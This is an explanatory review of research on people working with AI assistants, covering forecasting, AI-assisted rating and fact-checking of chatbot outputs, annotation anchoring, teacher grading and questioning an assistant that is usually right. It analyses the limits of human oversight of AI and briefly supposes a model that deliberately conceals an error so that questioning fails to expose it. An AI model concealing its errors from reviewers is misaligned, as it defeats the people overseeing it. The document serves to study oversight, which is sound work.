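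Schoenegger and colleagues present their figures as errors of the median forecast, but their description of the calculation could also mean the median of people's individual errors. In the invented example, the median individual error also gets worse, rising from 30 to 40. If this is what they calculated, the result describes typical people rather than crowds, and would mean that the biased assistant made the typical forecast worse while preventing some very large mistakes.

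The researchers conclude that there is no clear picture, which is fair because removing one question reverses the order. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fügener and colleagues found the same conflict between individuals and crowds in a 2021 experiment, where AI advice could make individuals more accurate while making their combined judgement worse.

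### Why a bad assistant might help

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the conversation itself helped, because discussing a question with a model that reasons in numbers makes people think harder, even if the model's numbers are poor. They also say that the model's statements of uncertainty may have helped, but these can't explain the biased assistant's effect if it expressed none, as instructed.

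A simpler explanation is that the assistant gave people a rough idea of how large the answer should be. Few people know how many commercial flights operate in a day, and someone guessing could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. A forecast 46% too high would still help them a lot. On that question, the biased assistant's users had an average error of only 0.03. If they had all copied its forecast, that figure would mean the standard deviation of the control group's errors was about 15 times the true number of flights. The biased assistant's group gave fewer extreme answers, which also supports this explanation.

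The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the control group had a weaker model and received no forecasts. A better test would use GPT-4-Turbo in every group, but have it only discuss the question in one group and only give a number in another.

If the benefit comes from knowing the rough size of the answer, it will mostly disappear when people estimate probabilities or answer yes-or-no questions. A probability estimate can be wrong by at most 100 percentage points, and an overconfident assistant may push people's errors closer to that limit.

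The experiment also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether either assistant made people more accurate than they would have been alone. The researchers think an overall loss is unlikely, because the control group's model was about as capable as free chatbots of the time and gave no forecasts. They didn't score the assistants' own forecasts on the same scale as people's, or report how often people rejected bad advice. The result therefore addresses only the first of the three yardsticks set out earlier, and only by comparison with a weaker assistant.

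### Copying the model, checking a guess, or reasoning with it

Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, did include people without AI. In this small pilot, 14 teams of three had one of four language models and 12 had none. The 30 yes-or-no questions came from Polymarket, a market where people bet real money on future events, and the answers became known between November 2025 and January 2026. Each team considered ten questions, but each member gave their own probabilities.

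Ming then grouped the people who had AI by how they used it. The errors are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so someone who answers 50% every time scores 25.

| Forecaster | People | Error |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the model to check a guess they already had | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| The four models alone, on average | – | 5.5 |
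| Market price | – | 3.5 |

The 42 people with AI had an average error of about 13.5, slightly lower than that of people without it but much higher than that of any of the models alone (4.6 to 7.1). According to Ming, the people with AI worked in three very different ways, which the average does not show.

The nine people who used the model to check a guess scored worse than if they had answered 50% every time. A forecaster can only score that badly by being confidently wrong fairly often. For example, someone who is 95% confident in every answer but right only 65% of the time scores about 32. Such overconfidence would fit the idea that the model made people surer of whatever they already believed. But the 95% confidence interval for this group runs from 20.6 to 42.7, so a few very poor forecasters may have produced much of the effect.

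People's styles may also result from their ability. Ming didn't assign anyone to a style, and the nine people who reasoned with the model scored higher on tests of intellectual humility, curiosity and reasoning than the other AI users. People without AI who scored higher on these tests also had lower errors, so the nine might have forecast well anyway. Ming doesn't report whether the person who sorted the participants knew their scores, or which models each group used.

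Some of the figures are also difficult to explain. People who adopted a model's answers should have scored about as well as the model, but they scored 10.4, while even the weakest model scored 7.1. Ming excluded one participant for having a negative Brier score, which is impossible for an average of squares and suggests an error in the data. Team members also discussed the questions together, so the results of the nine people in a group are not independent.

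The paper says that the people who reasoned with the model "matched or exceeded" the market, but their error of 3.8 was slightly worse than the market's 3.5. The confidence interval, from 3.5 to 4.1, allows for a tie. Some of them may also have seen the market price. According to Ming's notes, people in this group considered what the market might be missing. Anyone who copied the price would have had an error close to 3.5 without AI help. Ming plans a larger study that controls when people forecast relative to the market and, where feasible, assigns them to a style.

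Another 30 people used a weak model that Ming had adjusted to ask questions instead of giving answers. Those who would otherwise have copied it scored 14.9, about the same as people without AI. Talking to a model without getting a forecast didn't help them, which is some evidence against Schoenegger and colleagues' explanation. But this model, like the one in the earlier control group, was also weak, which could be why it didn't help.

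### Forecasting replications and sales

Chakravorti and colleagues instead had people and AI trade in the same market. They bet on whether published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the study, and the final price served as a probability estimate. The AI traders were simple programs trained on the results of 402 earlier replications. In April 2023, academics from six fields traded alongside them for 12 hours on five findings per field. In three fields, people also traded without the AI.

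The table shows the average gap between the final price and the outcome, where a price of 50% for every finding would score 0.50.

| Field | People alone | People and AI | AI traders alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.414 | 0.411 | 0.452 |
| Sociology | 0.536 | 0.424 | 0.472 |
| Psychology | 0.378 | 0.523 | 0.528 |
| Marketing | – | 0.490 | 0.430 |
| Political science | – | 0.386 | 0.480 |
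| Education | – | 0.488 | 0.458 |

The mixed markets did better than the AI alone in four of the six fields, though the difference in psychology was tiny. The figures only weakly support Chakravorti and colleagues' conclusion that the mixed markets "consistently matched or outperformed" both alternatives. People alone did much better than the mixed markets in psychology, and their average error was slightly lower across the three fields with all kinds of market (0.443 compared with 0.453). The mixed market's large lead over people alone in sociology came almost entirely from one of the five findings. None of the markets did much better than a constant forecast of 50%.

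The AI traders alone gave all 30 findings a final price above 60%, but 13 of the findings failed to replicate. When people joined the market, the final price fell below 50% for five findings. People therefore corrected two of the AI's 13 errors but also overturned three of its 17 correct predictions.

In the three fields where people also traded alone, the AI was wrong about seven findings. People trading alone gave four of those a probability below 50%, but the mixed market gave all seven at least 50%. This is a very small sample, and the result doesn't show that the AI changed anyone's mind. Each AI trader had $500 and each person only $25 per finding, so people may have disagreed with the AI without having enough money to move the price. Any system that averages people's judgements with an AI's can have this problem, because the weights limit how much of the AI's error people can correct.

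Chakravorti and colleagues also summarise two studies of sales forecasting. In a large field experiment with a retailer, Revilla and colleagues found that automated forecasts did best when demand was uncertain and the forecast covered a short period. Human adjustments improved accuracy when demand was more stable and the forecast extended further ahead. Managers might expect the opposite, since people often want to step in when things look uncertain. Fahse and Schmitt found that AI support made a bakery's next-day forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but also lowered sales. A bakery that bakes less wastes less but may run out, so a more accurate forecast isn't necessarily more profitable.

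### How AI forecasters now compare with people

Schoenegger and colleagues gave people a model that was not yet a good forecaster. In a recent real forecasting tournament, GPT-4 had not done statistically significantly better than random guessing, and it had done much worse than the human crowd. Since then, AI forecasters have become better than most people and nearly as good as the best human forecasters.

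In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that language models had overtaken ordinary members of the public on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. The median public forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. Superforecasters were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 compared with 0.101 for the best model. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

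The superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the Institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI is competing with a two-year-old snapshot. The company has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the Institute also says the comparison becomes less reliable over time. The Institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

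The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by having both sides answer the same new questions. According to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, well within what chance could produce. On a yes-or-no question, the AI team's score is

100 × ln(AI team's probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened).

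A score of −20, about what the AI team averaged in the second quarter of 2025, would mean the team typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, while a score of −0.26 would mean about 0.3% less. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. Combining more AI systems didn't help, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

The human forecasts in such comparisons may also include some help from AI. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a skilled forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, writes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and add to their own analysis. De Neufville also says that AI forecasters are sometimes too confident in their reasoning. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that existing systems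 often have calibration problems. So an assistant can now match experts in overall accuracy and still be overconfident on some questions.

For questions that people already bet on, copying the market price is a simpler alternative to both AI and human review. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared ForecastBench entrants with the market price they received alongside each question. Some of the 527 entrants had too few settled questions for the test. Nearly all the rest (442) did worse than the price, and none did reliably better after allowing for the number of comparisons. The best AI system and the superforecasters came closest.

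### What a reviewer can still add

An ordinary person who reviews a current AI's forecasts will usually be a worse forecaster than the AI. They can still improve the forecasts if they know something the AI doesn't, but not if they make the same mistakes. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, worked out how much the mistakes can overlap before the person can no longer improve the result.

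In their main model, the person knows how accurate their own forecasts are and how closely the AI's forecasts resemble them. What they don't know is how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. Byun and Wilder ask when the person can use the AI's forecast and be certain of doing better on average than without it. If the two sets of errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, this is possible as long as the AI's forecasts follow the truth to some minimum degree. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, it is possible only when

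γ < δ × N.

Here γ is the greatest plausible covariance (a measure of how much two quantities move together) between the person's errors and the AI's, and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth. N is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is noise. If δ is 0.10, a novice whose forecasts are 80% noise is certain to benefit from the AI when γ is below 0.08, while an expert whose forecasts are 20% noise is certain to benefit only when γ is below 0.02. An expert may still benefit when γ is higher, but can't be sure without first learning how good the AI is.

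Byun and Wilder then compared GPT-5's errors with people's. On ForecastBench questions, the correlation was 0.96, which would leave a reviewer with almost nothing to add. That figure may be unreliable, because the mean squared errors were 0.51 for people and 0.45 for GPT-5. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, and other ForecastBench results are far better than that. Either the sample was very unusual or the scoring was faulty. For example, if the outcomes were coded the wrong way round, good forecasts would look like large errors that people and AI share.

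Some correlation between a person's errors and an AI's is also unavoidable with yes-or-no events. If both sensibly give an event a 10% chance and it happens, both are off by 90 percentage points, although neither made a mistake the other could have caught.

Byun and Wilder's second set of data is more believable. People and GPT-5 predicted the size of effects in 43 social science experiments, and their errors had a correlation of 0.22. A cautious combination of the two sets of forecasts had about 3% less error than people's forecasts corrected for systematic error. When the researchers prompted GPT-5 to take a contrarian view, the correlation became −0.34 and the improvement rose to about 6%, even though GPT-5's own forecasts became less accurate. No other prompt they tried made the correlation negative on either set of questions.

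A less accurate assistant can be more useful to a reviewer if its mistakes differ from the reviewer's. The biased assistant in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment may have helped with the bitcoin question in this way, because many people's answers were far too low and the assistant's were too high.

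## Checking AI ratings of model outputs and other graded work

Unlike forecasts, ratings of essays, computer code or chatbot answers are rarely followed by an event that shows whether they were right, so a reviewer who accepts a bad one may never find out. The reviewer's final rating usually becomes the record, including any of the AI assistant's mistakes that the reviewer accepted.

Developers of language models collect many such ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers that people would rate highly. Developers also use ratings to evaluate finished models. As answers become longer and more technical, people find them harder to judge, so some developers have an AI rate or criticise each answer first. Researchers call this use of AI to help people supervise AI "scalable oversight" or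 "amplified oversight".

One-sided errors matter more here than in most reviewing. If an AI rater tends to approve false statements that sound authoritative, and reviewers accept those ratings, the developer will train the next model to make more such statements.

### An early critic for code

OpenAI tried this approach in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that comments on problems in code written by ChatGPT. To train it, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). The contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques like those the contractors rated highly.

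CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did without help. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per critique, but they made fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved.

McAleese and colleagues also gave contractors the critic's comments as a first draft, which they could edit, cut or add to. Contractors often deleted comments but less often added their own. The resulting critiques covered serious problems more fully than critiques people wrote alone, but no more fully than the critic's own. Contractors still accepted some of the critic's invented bugs, and their critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the critic's but more than those people wrote unaided.

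The human–AI pair still had an advantage over the critic alone. A critic that raises more points catches more bugs but also invents more, and McAleese and colleagues could adjust how many points theirs raised. No setting made the critic alone as thorough as the pair with as few false claims. The researchers did not know which balance between missed and invented bugs would produce the best training data.

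They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, other contractors reviewed the answer and the critique, and 24% of the time they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. The figure was 6% when a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique.

That comparison suggests the critic helps people more than the evidence can show. The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, which probably had more faults to begin with. Nobody independently checked whether the faults were real, so some contractors may have lowered a rating because of a problem the critic invented. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics could introduce "new consistent biases in labels", which might make the trained model worse, but they did not train a model on the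 assisted ratings to find out.

### Routing the doubtful cases to people

Besides a critic's comments, a reviewer could see an AI rater's verdict, its confidence, its reasoning or the sources it found. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared these at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using the task of checking facts in a chatbot's answers.

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, had given to real users. Three specially trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority view as correct.

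The AI rater was another version of Gemini. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict. This confidence matched the AI's accuracy fairly well.

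The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 people in the first experiment, who could search the web but had no AI assistant, were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote of the five or six people who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time.

On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people's majority votes were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Jain and colleagues therefore tried letting the AI decide the sentences it was confident about and people decide the rest. This routing raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%, a small but statistically significant gain of about 30 sentences.

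Routing missed more than half of the AI's errors. By these figures, the AI made about 236 errors, about 111 of them on the 280 doubtful sentences and the other 125 or so on sentences that nobody would check. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences. They measured it on a single task, so the result doesn't show how well routing works across a wider set of tasks.

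They write that routing needs a well-calibrated AI, but discrimination matters more, because an organisation could offset uniformly inflated confidence by raising the threshold.

### What the reviewer should see

People who receive only the doubtful sentences judge them better, on average, than the AI does, so the AI's help could make their judgements worse. To test this, Jain and colleagues ran a second wave of experiments with ten separate groups of about 72 people each. They drew the raters from the same pool as before and spread those who had taken part in the first experiment evenly across the groups.

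One group had no assistance. Six groups saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence. Another group saw only the AI's search results, and another saw those results with the quotations the AI had selected as evidence. The last group saw a "debate", in which the AI argued in one full output that the sentence was accurate and in another that it was not. Everyone with assistance read several warnings that it could be misleading.

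The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 doubtful sentences for five of the ten groups.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Where the AI's verdict was right | Where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
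| Debate | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. One caption in the paper gives 69.3% for raters without assistance, but the split between right and wrong verdicts is consistent with 67.3%.

Seeing the AI's verdict with its reasoning raised people's accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right (g in the earlier accounting rule) and lowered it by about 16 points when the AI was wrong (l). The display would therefore raise overall accuracy only if the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. It was right on 60.5% of these sentences, and the overall gain of 2.5 points was not statistically significant. Adding the AI's confidence did not prevent the harm from wrong verdicts, even though its confidence was always low on these sentences. People also did worse on the AI's errors when they saw its verdict and confidence without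 reasoning.

Overall accuracy improved significantly only when the display showed evidence without a verdict. This display helped people when the AI was right, and they did about as well as they did alone when it was wrong. They had to draw their own conclusion from the quotations, and the AI could find useful sources even when it misjudged them.

This doesn't show that people can resist misleading evidence. Jain and colleagues classed the AI as wrong if its final verdict was wrong, and they note that the evidence in those cases may have been sound. A harder test would separately examine the cases where the quotations supported the wrong answer.

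The overall gain is also uncertain. Its p-value was 0.023, and the researchers compared each of nine displays against no assistance. If none of the displays had any effect, at least one of nine independent comparisons would have a p-value that low about 19% of the time.

The debate display didn't lead people to over-rely on the AI, but it also didn't help them when the AI was right. It contained twice as much text as any other display, so people may have ignored it. The AI also hadn't been trained to argue both sides.

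Raters took longer with every AI assistance display than without one. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues doubled the hourly pay of raters who were right at least 80% of the time, but overall accuracy did not change significantly. Raters who saw verdicts with reasoning were still less accurate than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong.

### When raters have had practice

Jain and colleagues got their best result by combining routing with evidence. They collected more ratings from people who saw the evidence, took majority votes on the 280 doubtful sentences, and let the AI decide the rest. Accuracy reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for routing to people without assistance and 87.7% for the AI alone.

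Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may explain part of that two-point advantage. The people without assistance took part in the first experiment, while the people who later rated with evidence included some who had already done the task.

A third wave of experiments allowed a fairer comparison, because people with and without assistance took part at the same time. By then, many had practised on this task or similar ones. Raters without assistance were right 74.1% of the time on the doubtful sentences, and showing raters evidence no longer made a significant difference. Those who saw all the assistance, including verdicts and confidence, were right 70.0% of the time, which was significantly worse.

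| Who decided the 280 doubtful sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| The AI | 87.7% |
| First wave, no assistance | 89.3% |
| Later raters, with evidence | 91.3% |
| Third wave, no assistance | 90.3% |
| Third wave, with evidence | 90.5% |
| Third wave, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Each human result in the table is a majority vote, but the number of votes per sentence differed between waves, so comparisons are safest within the third wave. In that wave, routing still improved on the AI alone, but showing people evidence added almost nothing, and showing them everything lowered accuracy by more than a point.

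Jain and colleagues conclude that assistance has to change as raters improve. The improvement may not have come entirely from practice, since better raters may also have been more likely to return. Either way, a developer who tests a display on less practised raters can't assume it will help experienced ones.

The results also don't mean that developers should always hide verdicts, because some displays with verdicts helped people more than evidence did on sentences where the AI was more confident, and so more often right. But the AI alone did even better on those sentences, so asking people to rate them didn't improve accuracy.

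### Anchoring on a suggested label

People who see a suggested answer tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. When several people rate the same item, they may all start from the same suggestion, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that the rating is right.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, the excerpts were about health and vaccination during the pandemic, and annotators chose from 20 themes, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators worked alone, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4.

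Without suggestions, a majority of the five people chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. The share that all five chose rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%. Much of this agreement came from the shared suggestions, but a researcher who treats agreement as a sign of quality would have been reassured by it.

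This task often had no single right answer, so some of the change may have been an improvement if GPT-4's suggestions included themes that people had overlooked. But the suggestions also changed the apparent findings. Annotators working alone found four excerpts in which people based their vaccination decisions on data, while those with GPT-4's suggestions found 19.

The suggestions also distorted the evaluation of GPT-4 itself. Schroeder and colleagues scored its labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of its labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels it found. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. When the researchers repeated the test with suggestions from another model, Llama, Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

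Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions were more confident in their work but no faster. They averaged 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds without suggestions, though they spent part of the extra time answering a question about the suggestions.

A large comparison in search-engine research suggests that editing an AI's ratings may add little, even when it doesn't distort them. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) covers 77 sets of results that 19 teams submitted to an evaluation run by the US standards institute NIST. It compared fully human ratings of each document's relevance with fully automatic ratings and with two mixed methods. In one, people edited the AI's ratings, and in the other, they rated documents that the AI had already filtered. According to *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), the mixed methods "do not appear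 to have obvious tangible benefits over fully automatic processes".

### Which errors reviewers notice

Whether reviewers correct an AI's suggestion also depends on what they need to know to spot the error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted several kinds of error. Each person saw ten tables, with the rules for a correct figure at the bottom of the screen.

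| Planted error | How often people caught it |
|---|---|
| Mistyped or invented figure | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Figure that broke the rules | 31% |

People could find the first two kinds of error by comparing the figure with the table. To find the third, they had to understand the rules, and most did not. Not understanding the rules also made people reject correct figures. On one table, only 21% accepted a correct AI figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the rules. Everyone saw the AI's figures, so the experiment doesn't show how many of these mistakes came from anchoring and how many from the difficulty of the task.

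Beck and colleagues also tested three other conditions. Making the first three figures all correct or all wrong had no clear effect on how people treated the later ones. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of people did not improve accuracy. When people had to enter the right figure after rejecting the AI's, they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall and may have risen slightly, from 66% to 68%.

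About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey about their opinions of AI at least a week earlier. Those who viewed AI more favourably missed more of its errors. Sceptics rejected more correct figures but were more accurate overall. More than half of the figures in this task were wrong, which favoured people inclined to reject them, so sceptics might lose their advantage with a more accurate AI.

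Reviewers may do better if the AI shows them where to look instead of what score to give. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), an AI marked possible mistakes in translations, and people corrected the marks before giving each translation their own score. The quality of the ratings stayed the same, while the time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31. Zouhar and colleagues found little automation bias. They had designed the AI to mark too much rather than too little, so people had the easier job of removing false marks instead of searching for missed mistakes. As with Jain and colleagues' evidence display, people reached the final judgement without seeing the AI's.

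### Teachers and a wrong mark

Most of these raters were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether teachers, who mark work for a living, would correct a plainly wrong mark.

In the experiment, 1,339 teachers in Greece each marked one piece of student work in their own subject. Before marking, they saw a recommended mark of 5 out of 10 and a list stating which of the student's five answers were right. For some teachers, four answers were right, so the work deserved 8 and the recommended mark was too harsh. For the rest, only one was right, so the work deserved 2 and the recommended mark was too lenient. The researchers also randomly told teachers that the recommended mark came from either an AI or a human colleague.

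The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' marks were from the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off.

| Recommended mark | Fair mark | Average error, "colleague" | Average error, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers stayed further from the fair mark if they thought the harsh mark came from an AI rather than a colleague. The averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. After adjusting for teachers' backgrounds, subjects and regions, Goulas and colleagues estimate a difference of 0.30 points, which they report as 22% in their summary. When the mark was too lenient, the difference between the AI and the colleague was small and not statistically significant.

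The paper's main text reports these averages but not how many teachers missed the error. If every teacher had either left the 5 or corrected it fully, 53% would have missed the AI's harsh error and 46% the colleague's. For the lenient error, 60% would have missed the AI's and 64% the colleague's. The real numbers could be quite different, because teachers could also choose a mark in between.

A large part of the error in the recommended mark remained whether it came from the AI or a colleague, and more remained when the mark was too lenient. Anchoring may not explain all of this, since a teacher might give a weak student more than 2 out of 10 for effort, whatever the recommendation. Every teacher saw a recommended mark, so the experiment can't show what they would have given without one. Its firmest result is the difference between the AI and the colleague when the recommended mark was too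 harsh.

Goulas and colleagues think teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. Megalokonomou said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence". Teachers rated the AI or colleague on qualities such as ability and responsibility after giving their mark. In a statistical analysis, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the AI's effect on harsh marks, and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These shares overlap, so they can't be added.

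This explanation is weaker than those percentages suggest. Teachers rated the AI's ability lower than the colleague's in both the harsh and the lenient case, which is hard to reconcile with their following the harsh AI because they thought it more able. The order of the questions is also a problem, because a teacher who had just accepted a mark might rate its source more highly to justify the decision. Goulas and colleagues call this part of the evidence suggestive.

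The AI label had a significant effect on harsh marks among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those who were confident with technology. It had no significant effect among older teachers, those with only a first degree or those less confident with technology. In the university's account, the first three groups were the most likely to defer to a harsh AI. But the estimates overlap for some of these comparisons, and the paper includes a caution about the differences.

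The task was easier than real marking, because the list told teachers which answers were right. Teachers who overlook an error here might overlook more when they have to judge an essay themselves. But they also had little reason to be careful, since no student's mark depended on the answer. Half of them finished the survey in about seven minutes. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) registered a further experiment, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, to test whether context and explanations help teachers tell good AI marks from bad ones.

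### Where AI marks go wrong

Whether teachers' deference to harsh marks matters in practice depends on how often AI systems mark too harshly, and for whom. Studies disagree about whether AI tends to be too harsh or too generous. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* reports a test on 50 bioscience essays in which two versions of ChatGPT usually gave higher average marks than people. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) cites two other studies in which AI marked more generously than people, and a study of 4,315 essays in which AI marked more harshly.

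Averages can also hide errors in both directions. The University of Cambridge describes research in which AI systems showed a "central tendency bias", keeping marks too close to the middle. On average, every AI system gave several points less to essays that people had marked at 75 out of 100, a clear first-class mark. Teachers in the study by Goulas et al. were more willing to accept this kind of harsh error from an AI than from a colleague.

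Correlation, the usual measure of agreement, can miss bias and miscalibration in AI marks. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* found a correlation of 0.97 between an AI's total marks and people's on handwritten university exams. Correlation shows whether two sets of marks rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. An AI's marks would correlate perfectly with the human marks even if it gave every student five points fewer, or moved every human mark halfway towards the average.

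The exam study concludes that the AI is not reliable enough to replace instructors for students near grade boundaries, where a small error can change the result. It recommends that a person review every mark before it becomes official. However, reviewers who see the AI's mark first may start from it, as the annotators in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment apparently did. For scripts near a boundary, a university could have the second marker grade the work before seeing the AI's mark. This would take longer than approving the AI's mark, but agreement between the two marks would be better evidence that the mark is right.

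## Checking AI answers that the reviewer could not have produced

The teachers who marked student work could have marked it without help. Someone with no legal training who checks an AI's answer about contract law has a harder job, because their own first answer is little better than a guess and they may not recognise a bad argument. Accepting every AI answer is then often the most accurate simple policy, but it catches none of the AI's errors.

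### When deferring is the best policy

Suppose an assistant answers two-option questions and is right 75% of the time. A reviewer who knows nothing about the subject would score 50% by guessing and 75% by copying the assistant.

To do better than copying, the reviewer has to override the assistant on the right questions. With two options, overriding a wrong answer gains a right one, and overriding a right answer loses one. If the assistant is right with probability p, and the reviewer overrides a share h of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones, the reviewer's accuracy is

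p + (1 − p)·h − p·f.

This is higher than p only if h/f is greater than p/(1 − p). If the assistant is right 75% of the time, the reviewer has to override wrong answers at more than three times the rate of right ones. A reviewer who overrides 40% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones can partly tell them apart, but scores 70%, which is lower than the assistant alone. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, the ratio has to be above 19, so a reviewer whose skill stays the same can go from raising accuracy to lowering it as the assistant improves.

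Simply accepting the assistant's answers is a hard baseline to beat. Many experiments on overseeing advanced AI avoid this baseline by having the assistant argue for the wrong answer half of the time, so copying it is no better than tossing a coin. These experiments differ from real use, where assistants are usually right and reviewers know it.

### Questioning an assistant that is usually right

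*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with an assistant that was right on three quarters of the questions. An extended version, *Confirmation bias* (2025), describes the first experiment in full. In it, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They gave a first answer, questioned the assistant as much as they liked, and answered again. They could not use other sources.

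The assistant was GPT-3.5 Turbo. (One passage in the extended version names GPT-4, but the method description and the published paper both name GPT-3.5.) The researchers had asked the model every question beforehand, and they gave each participant three questions it had answered correctly and one it had not. Participants knew that the assistant was right most of the time. They also had advice on cross-examining it, such as restarting the conversation to see whether it would give the same answer.

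Questioning the assistant raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's original answers. This shortfall was statistically significant.

They did have some sense of when the model was wrong. On average, they moved towards its original answer by 1.51 in log-odds when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who started at 50% would end at 82% in the first case and 69% in the second.

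The rule above shows why this was not enough. Participants ended with the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions (37.5%) that the model had got wrong. Their overall score implies that they rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. They therefore overrode wrong answers about twice as often as right ones, but they needed to do so more than three times as often to beat copying the model. Compared with copying, they gained 72 right answers and lost about 103.

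Even the count of 72 overstates how many errors people caught. Recchia and colleagues read those conversations and found that the assistant had supported the right answer in 20 of them. Another 12 included apparent slips and cases where participants had learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, about 21% of the model's errors, participants got contradictory statements from the assistant, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both.

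Looking for contradictions works best on a model that is confused. A model that holds a consistent but false view, or deliberately conceals an error, may not contradict itself. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's questioning on 72 new questions, and offered a £6 bonus if this raised accuracy by at least ten percentage points. Nobody earned the bonus, although one person's long conversations raised accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. Those conversations seem to have worked by making the model reconsider its answer, which did not require the person to spot the error.

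### Reading arguments for both answers

Half of the participants also read an argument by the assistant for each of the two answers before asking questions. They moved towards the model's original answer by 1.07 in log-odds, compared with 1.60 for the others. Their final accuracy was 73%, not significantly different from the model's 75%. The others scored 69%, significantly lower than the model.

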